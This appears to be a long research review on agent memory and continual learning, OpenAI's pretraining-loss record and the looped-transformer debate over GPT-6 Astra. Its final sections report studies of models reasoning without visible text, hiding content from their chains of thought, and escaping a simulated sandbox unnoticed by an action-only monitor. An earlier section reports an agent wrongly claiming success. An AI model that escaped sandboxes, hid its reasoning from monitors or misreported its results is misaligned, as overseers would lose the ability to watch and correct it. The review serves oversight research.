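Several studies plot an agent's success as it completes more tasks. Ouyang and colleagues do so for 182 tasks on a website's administration pages, where the agent with memory has the higher cumulative success rate. *Use and Disuse* (2026) plots cumulative accuracy for several memory systems over streams of 150 tasks, in which the agent is given the right answer after each task. In a longer run on one of the benchmarks, the paper's own system fluctuated but made modest further gains, while A-Mem showed little sustained improvement.

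A cumulative average can keep rising after an agent has stopped learning. Suppose that memory adds nothing on the first 20 tasks and 10 points on each task after that. The average gain over all tasks so far is 5 points after 40 tasks, 8 after 100 and 8.9 after 180, although the agent learned nothing after the 20th task.

Scoring each stretch of tasks separately avoids this problem. The design of *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) is suitable because GPT-5.5 works through 200 tasks for each of four users in blocks of 20. But each block has only 80 tasks across all users, so its success rate could easily be off by 5 percentage points or more.

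*FLEX* (2025) plots accuracy against the size of the memory instead. An agent went through the same school mathematics problems five times, and its library of lessons grew from 1,001 entries to 1,904. Accuracy on those problems rose from 81.2 to 94.2 percent, but on new problems it rose only from 81.3 to 83.3 percent, compared with 80.8 percent without a library. *FLEX* calls this a scaling law of experience, but the library less than doubled in size, and most of the improvement was on problems the agent had already seen. The library had also almost stopped growing by the fifth pass, which added 64 entries, compared with 576 on the second.

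*Mem²Evolve* (2026) likewise found that a small initial memory brought most of the gain, with diminishing returns from enlarging it. This is unsurprising when the tasks are similar, because a website has only so many quirks to learn. A more varied stream of tasks offers more to learn, but each lesson applies to fewer of them. On present evidence, performance rises early and then flattens, though none of these streams is long enough to show what happens after thousands of tasks.

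### What a fair test needs

An agent with memory reads more text and makes extra model calls, so a fair test compares it with the same model without memory at an equal token budget. The test tasks must be new, because otherwise the agent's notes may contain the answers. The test also needs to be repeated with the tasks in different orders, since early lessons affect what the agent does later. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) adds that a single average can't separate success as the agent works through a stream of tasks from performance on held-out tasks, or show whether the agent has forgotten how to do earlier tasks.

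None of these experiments clearly meets all the conditions. AgentStream comes closest, with the same models, new tasks and three task orders, but its main comparison doesn't equalize tokens. Token use was nearly equal in ReasoningBank. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) tried five task orders, but with a small model on short programming problems. *EdgeBench* (2026) equalized time by giving Claude Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour attempts at each of 17 tasks. The continuous run did better, so experience helped more than repeated attempts, though only within a single task. The agent also kept its unfinished work, which may have helped more than any lesson it learned.

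The results don't show that stronger models gain more from memory, as they should if memory made training compute more valuable. In AgentStream, the middle model gained most. On ReasoningBank's shopping tasks, the small Gemma 3 12B gained 7.0 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10.7 and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.4. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weak model solves too few tasks to write useful notes, while a strong one has less left to learn. However, their weakest model, GPT-5.4, is a doubtful example because the test framework may have held it back. It scored 2 percent on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, while the other two models scored 38 and 52 percent.

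The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. FLEX raised scores on school mathematics by 6.6 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 2.1 points for GPT-4. But GPT-4 made few errors without memory, and memory removed 34 percent of them, compared with 26 percent of the small model's errors. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) found no consistent relation between a model's initial score and its gain across four combinations of model and agent.

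### Searching the raw record instead

An agent may answer questions about past conversations better if it keeps the full record and searches it. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval of passages from the original conversation, using three models and three benchmarks. When the amount of retrieved text was roughly matched, the memory systems scored lower in 75 of 99 comparisons. Many of the questions ask for a specific detail, which favours plain retrieval. In the same team's tests on records of past tasks, distilled strategies could beat raw logs on web tasks, but several memory methods fell behind on tool-use tasks.

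Part of the loss happens when the system writes its notes, because the summary omits details that are needed later. Other details survive but are harder to find because they are reworded or scattered over several notes. Searching the original text alongside the notes recovered much of the loss, and on one benchmark it raised the scores of three memory systems by 3 to 9 points.

The model that writes the notes also limits how useful they are to later models. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested models on 152 questions about one long conversation. GPT-4o-mini answered 78 percent correctly from facts extracted by Mem0 and 74 percent from the whole conversation. The newer GPT-6 Luna answered 80 percent correctly from Mem0's facts and 92 percent from the whole conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87 percent with a Zep fact store it had written itself, but 45 percent with one written by GPT-4o-mini.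 Each figure comes from a single run.

General strategies may transfer between models better than facts do. In the FLEX experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved as many competition problems with a library written by a weaker Claude model as with its own, although the test had only 30 problems. An agent could therefore keep some of its lessons after a model upgrade, but not the saved internal states described earlier.

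Raw records eventually become too long to read in full. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) offers a way to search them. The method keeps the long text outside the model, as a variable in a programming session, and the model writes code to inspect, search and split the text. The model can then call a fresh copy of itself on each piece and combine the answers, so no single call has to process the whole text.

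On texts longer than about 16,000 tokens, GPT-5 used in this way consistently outperformed GPT-5 reading the text directly. Running code was enough to handle inputs longer than the context window, while recursive calls helped most when the answer depended on many parts of the text. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the smaller GPT-5-mini used recursively also beat ordinary GPT-5 on difficult long-text benchmarks, at a lower cost per question. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, found that deeper recursion, in which the copies made further copies, led to redundant calls and very high token use.

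These experiments gave the model the text, so they don't test whether it learns from experience. But an agent could search its own logs in the same way. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found that giving the model a long context remained highly competitive, and that memory helped most when the current context was insufficient or the task was hard.

### When experience misleads

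A wrong lesson can do lasting harm because the agent keeps retrieving it. *AdMem* (2026) found that an agent using procedures learned from successful attempts did worse than one without memory in seven of eight task domains, in a single run of each. Success is a crude signal because a successful attempt may include useless or lucky steps. AdMem has the agent predict the result of each action, gives credit according to what happens, and removes notes that prove unhelpful. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which also deals with coincidences mistaken for lessons, found that checking notes when the agent writes them took fewer tokens than repairing them after each retrieval.

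Lessons are more reliable when the agent can tell whether it succeeded. On a task of labelling financial terms, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it received the correct answer after each attempt, but lowered it to 67.3 percent without that feedback. In AppWorld, running the code provides feedback automatically.

An agent can also lose information when it revises its notes. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that asked a model to rewrite its entire memory after every task. At one step the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model achieved with no memory. ACE avoids this by editing individual entries.

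Even good notes can interfere with one another. In Ouyang's experiments, notes from one similar task raised success on the shopping tasks from 39.0 to 49.7 percent, but notes from four raised it only to 44.4. As a store grows, more notes will resemble any given task without being useful for it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a rule which helps with one kind of task can cause errors when the agent retrieves it for every task.

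One remedy is to choose notes by how much they help instead of how similar they look. *UpliftMem* (2026) does this by comparing results with and without the notes, while *MemComposer* (2026) trains a model to select them. On customer-service tasks for a shop, *MemComposer* scored 60.0 percent with 9,200 tokens of notes per task. Using the ten most similar notes scored 57.5 percent and took 24,300 tokens.

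Notes can also become wrong after the agent writes them. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated services that changed without warning. In one case, a calendar renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the calendar before kept writing "attendees", although the new name was visible to it. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, and the agent reported success even though the event had no participants.

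When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded in 63 percent of tasks without experience, 100 percent with valid experience and 23 percent with outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, success after a change fell with experience, from 46 percent for agents with one earlier task to 33 percent with three and 26 percent with ten, because the more experienced agents almost never checked the documentation.

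Telling the agent that the service had changed raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised success to 99 percent, but hardly helped when the documentation was incomplete. Having the agent check the stored result after each action raised success to 91 percent with complete documentation and from 23 to 69 percent with incomplete documentation. These checks more than doubled the number of model calls, which offsets some of the effort that memory saves.

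### Updating the weights between tasks

Training the model on its own experience avoids retrieval. The changes to its weights have to last, unlike the temporary updates some models make while reading a single text. Each new round of training also alters weights that hold older knowledge, and the resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that an agent's performance can improve after one round of such training, then progressively collapse as the training is repeated. General principles seemed to survive repeated updates better than records of particular cases. The survey also notes that an agent with fixed weights can still forget in practice, because adding and removing notes can reduce its performance on earlier tasks. But if the agent has kept its original logs, it can rebuild damaged notes from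 them, whereas undoing a bad weight update means restoring an earlier copy of the model and losing everything it has learned since.

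## Do the newest frontier models improve faster because of their architecture?

Frontier developers rarely publish data that would let outsiders compare designs at the largest scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released on November 22, 2026, is a partial exception. It reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one as a base model, before reinforcement learning, on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

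According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Two days later, the evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second.

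Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5.

### Loss against date is not loss against compute

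METR's graph has dates, not compute, on its horizontal axis. If OpenAI kept the same design and suddenly spent much more on each run, the graph would bend downward even though the scaling curve had not changed.

The amount of extra compute that the fall in loss represents depends on the loss floor for this text, which is unknown. The table assumes that reducible loss shrinks with compute C as C^(-1/6), the exponent Liu and Gore derive for ordinary transformers.

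| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 53 times |

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or roughly 140-fold over the three and a half years after GPT-4. With any of these floors, an unchanged scaling law and steady growth in compute could have produced the whole fall since GPT-4. The timing still needs explaining, because there was almost no progress for three years and then a great deal in a few months. The calculation is rough because OpenAI's compute may not have grown at the average rate, and the exponent for its code may differ from the one for web text.

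A new architecture could also speed up progress temporarily without steepening the scaling curve. Suppose OpenAI adopted a design that needed half the compute to reach the same loss at every scale. Reducible loss would see a one-time drop of 11 percent. If the irreducible loss is 0.5 nats, that is about 0.045 nats at GPT-4's level, or two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. On a graph of loss against date, the drop would look like a sharp acceleration.

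In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the record as evidence that pretraining still yields gains, but he would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

### Could the measurement exaggerate the break?

Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss about 5 percent higher per token. At GPT-4's level that is almost 0.05 nats. An uncorrected switch would hide progress before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look more abrupt, but it couldn't cause that fall.

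The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out dataset is small.

The test text is also all code, so some of the break could come from a change in training data. More or better code in the training mix would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase, perhaps by much more than on ordinary prose. Raschka cites the share of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

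### A backlog of research and chips

The main objection to METR's framing is that a simpler explanation fits the dates. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining in the preceding two years.

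On this account, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research. It then had far more computing power than its previous models had used, and could train several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so the schedule is feasible. gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. gw also calls the main plot "clickbaity" and expects many people won't read beyond it.

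GPT-4.5 gives this account some support. If a larger model had reached GPT-5.5's loss a year or so earlier, the flat stretch partly reflects OpenAI's decision not to keep building models of that size. There is also a little direct evidence on compute. Nvidia's chief executive has said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell processors, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of a long essay by Raschka. If each processor sustained 10^15 operations per second for three months, the total would be about 8 × 10^26 FLOPs, several times the level that the largest runs of 2025 probably passed. The rate and duration are guesses, and some of that compute presumably went to reinforcement learning.

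The backlog account is compatible with a role for architecture, because two years of research may well have included design changes. But it doesn't require a steeper scaling curve. Many constant-factor gains, released together and combined with a larger budget, would be enough to explain the faster improvement.

### Did AI do the research?

Another possible explanation is AI-assisted research, in which models write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic, using internal evidence, and estimated that progress on Anthropic's AECI, an index of benchmark scores, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, though the evidence is not decisive.

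Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original pace,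 but each company sped up only once. The later speed-up could therefore have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

That argument applies to benchmark scores. It can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, because pretraining comes before any reinforcement learning. But it shows that late adoption of known methods can easily be mistaken for a new cause. OpenAI's break came in early 2026, which fits both AI assistance and the backlog, so the date alone isn't enough to choose between them.

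### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's release with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). It shows Anthropic's pretraining loss beside OpenAI's, and both fall over time. The levels aren't comparable unless both companies use the same test text and correct for their tokenizers, because a loss of 0.8 on one company's code may be harder to reach than 0.7 on another's.

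Both charts also have time on the horizontal axis, so neither can show whether the improvement came from a better design or a bigger budget.

The companies published these figures for a policy purpose. Pachocki proposed a series of shared thresholds, defined by loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise to stay below a threshold until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

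### Why broader scores show no matching break

Scores on two broad indices of ability, the ECI and the MCI, have not begun rising faster since February 2026, though they might have been expected to if loss has fallen so much faster since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's method.

The clearest acceleration in frontier models came before the newest ones, while loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The exception was an index built from WeirdML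 V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025, during the long period in which its pretraining loss hardly changed. But o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't, so they fall on opposite sides of the largest jump in Epoch AI's data. Pachocki notes that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, which is why the method greatly improved problem-solving with almost no effect on the recorded loss.

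In a METR research note dated December 5, Megan Kinniment and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that the explanation is a hypothesis. A model with a much lower loss could start well ahead when it has to answer at once, but gain less from each extra thousand tokens of reasoning than an older model did. Given a long time to think, it would then end up only as far ahead as the old trend predicted.

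The backlog story is compatible with this. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI improved its models mainly by teaching them to use more tokens, and in 2026 it also improved the base models. The indices could rise steadily throughout, even though the source of improvement changed.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The architectural explanation centres on one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About two days before its release, the technology publication The Information reported, citing inside sources, that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. It also reported that this design can make some or all of a model's reasoning invisible.

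According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's Pachocki replied after the release that the computation depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race toward unmonitorable systems. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document that accompanies the release, acknowledges that the model's reasoning traces have become harder to monitor. The claim that Astra loops its layers comes from The Information's sources, not from these OpenAI statements.

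Pachocki's statement is compatible with a small loop. A model with as many layers as GPT-4 that ran all of them twice would be exactly at the limit, and so would an ordinary model with twice as many layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with openly available weights, uses this kind of loop, running the same 22 layers twice for a total depth of 44. Its developers found that a third pass still improved the model, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Pachocki's statement rules out anything like the puzzle-solving models that run for thousands of steps.

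Doubling a model's depth could still matter. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking swapped objects, going from 32 layers to 64 raises the number of swaps a transformer can follow from 64 to about 16,000. Trained models may not achieve this, and written reasoning still adds far more sequential computation than the extra layers do.

The published experiments on looped models give little reason to credit looping for the loss record. With two passes, looped models have at best roughly matched ordinary ones at equal training compute. OpenAI may have found a better version, but a loop of the known kind would be unlikely to lower the loss by more than 0.1 nats. Architectural changes with larger measured gains, such as mixtures of experts with more and smaller experts, have attracted much less attention in the argument about Astra.

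### Reasoning that nobody can read

Loops attracted attention mainly because of concerns about oversight. Developers often use a second model to read an agent's chain of thought and flag harmful plans. Computation inside the layers leaves no text for that model to read. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' complaint that Astra reasons less in visible text than its predecessors. In a co-written 2025 paper, Pachocki had asked developers to report changes of this kind.

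In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka treats Astra's looped design as a rumour and argues that looping doesn't explain the model's shorter reasoning. Raschka's simpler explanation is that a more capable model needs fewer reasoning tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. In the earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody attributed the difference to hidden reasoning in Sol.

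Fewer mistakes in written work may well explain shorter chains of thought, but they can't explain a better ability to reason without one. Researchers have measured that ability separately by making models answer without written steps. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model in the tests had managed only problems that take such a student about 6 minutes.

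Pretraining seems to be a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a lower base-model loss and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data instead increased a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

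This partly supports Raschka, since Astra's base model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and would probably reason better without text even if it had no loop. It also means the oversight problem doesn't depend on who is right about architecture, because any method that lowers pretraining loss, including plain extra compute, should let models do more reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link and warns that a looped design could add to the effect.

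The institute also has results on monitoring when the reasoning text is missing or unreliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

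In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for an unnamed developer's model, code-named DERWENT. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

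Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. They still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the test doesn't show how often models do it without being asked.

### Which data would settle the cause

The most useful missing figure is the training compute behind each of OpenAI's 13 losses. If the newest models lie on the older models' curve of loss against compute, more compute explains the break. If they lie below it by a constant factor, OpenAI has found a one-off gain. If the gap grows with compute, the newer models' curve has a steeper slope or a lower floor. Reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem, and adding a test set of ordinary prose would show whether the gain is specific to code.

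Even a complete plot of loss against compute couldn't separate the effect of architecture from that of data, because OpenAI changed both between models. To separate them, someone would have to train both the 2023 and 2026 designs on both the old and the new data, with several compute budgets. None of the runs would need to be near frontier scale, but the budgets should span at least a factor of a thousand, and each design would need to be tuned separately at every size. The four curves would show how much each change contributes and whether that contribution grows with compute.

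Testing the role of AI assistance requires a dated list of the improvements in each model, noting who or what found each one. If most of the improvements date from before early 2026, when the break occurred, the backlog account is probably right.

To aid oversight, draganover asks every frontier developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its base models' losses relate to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. If developers also disclosed how many times each model runs its layers, outsiders could compare looped and ordinary models with the same loss. If a looped model could do much longer tasks than an ordinary one without written reasoning, that would show that looping itself lets the model do reasoning that outsiders can't see.
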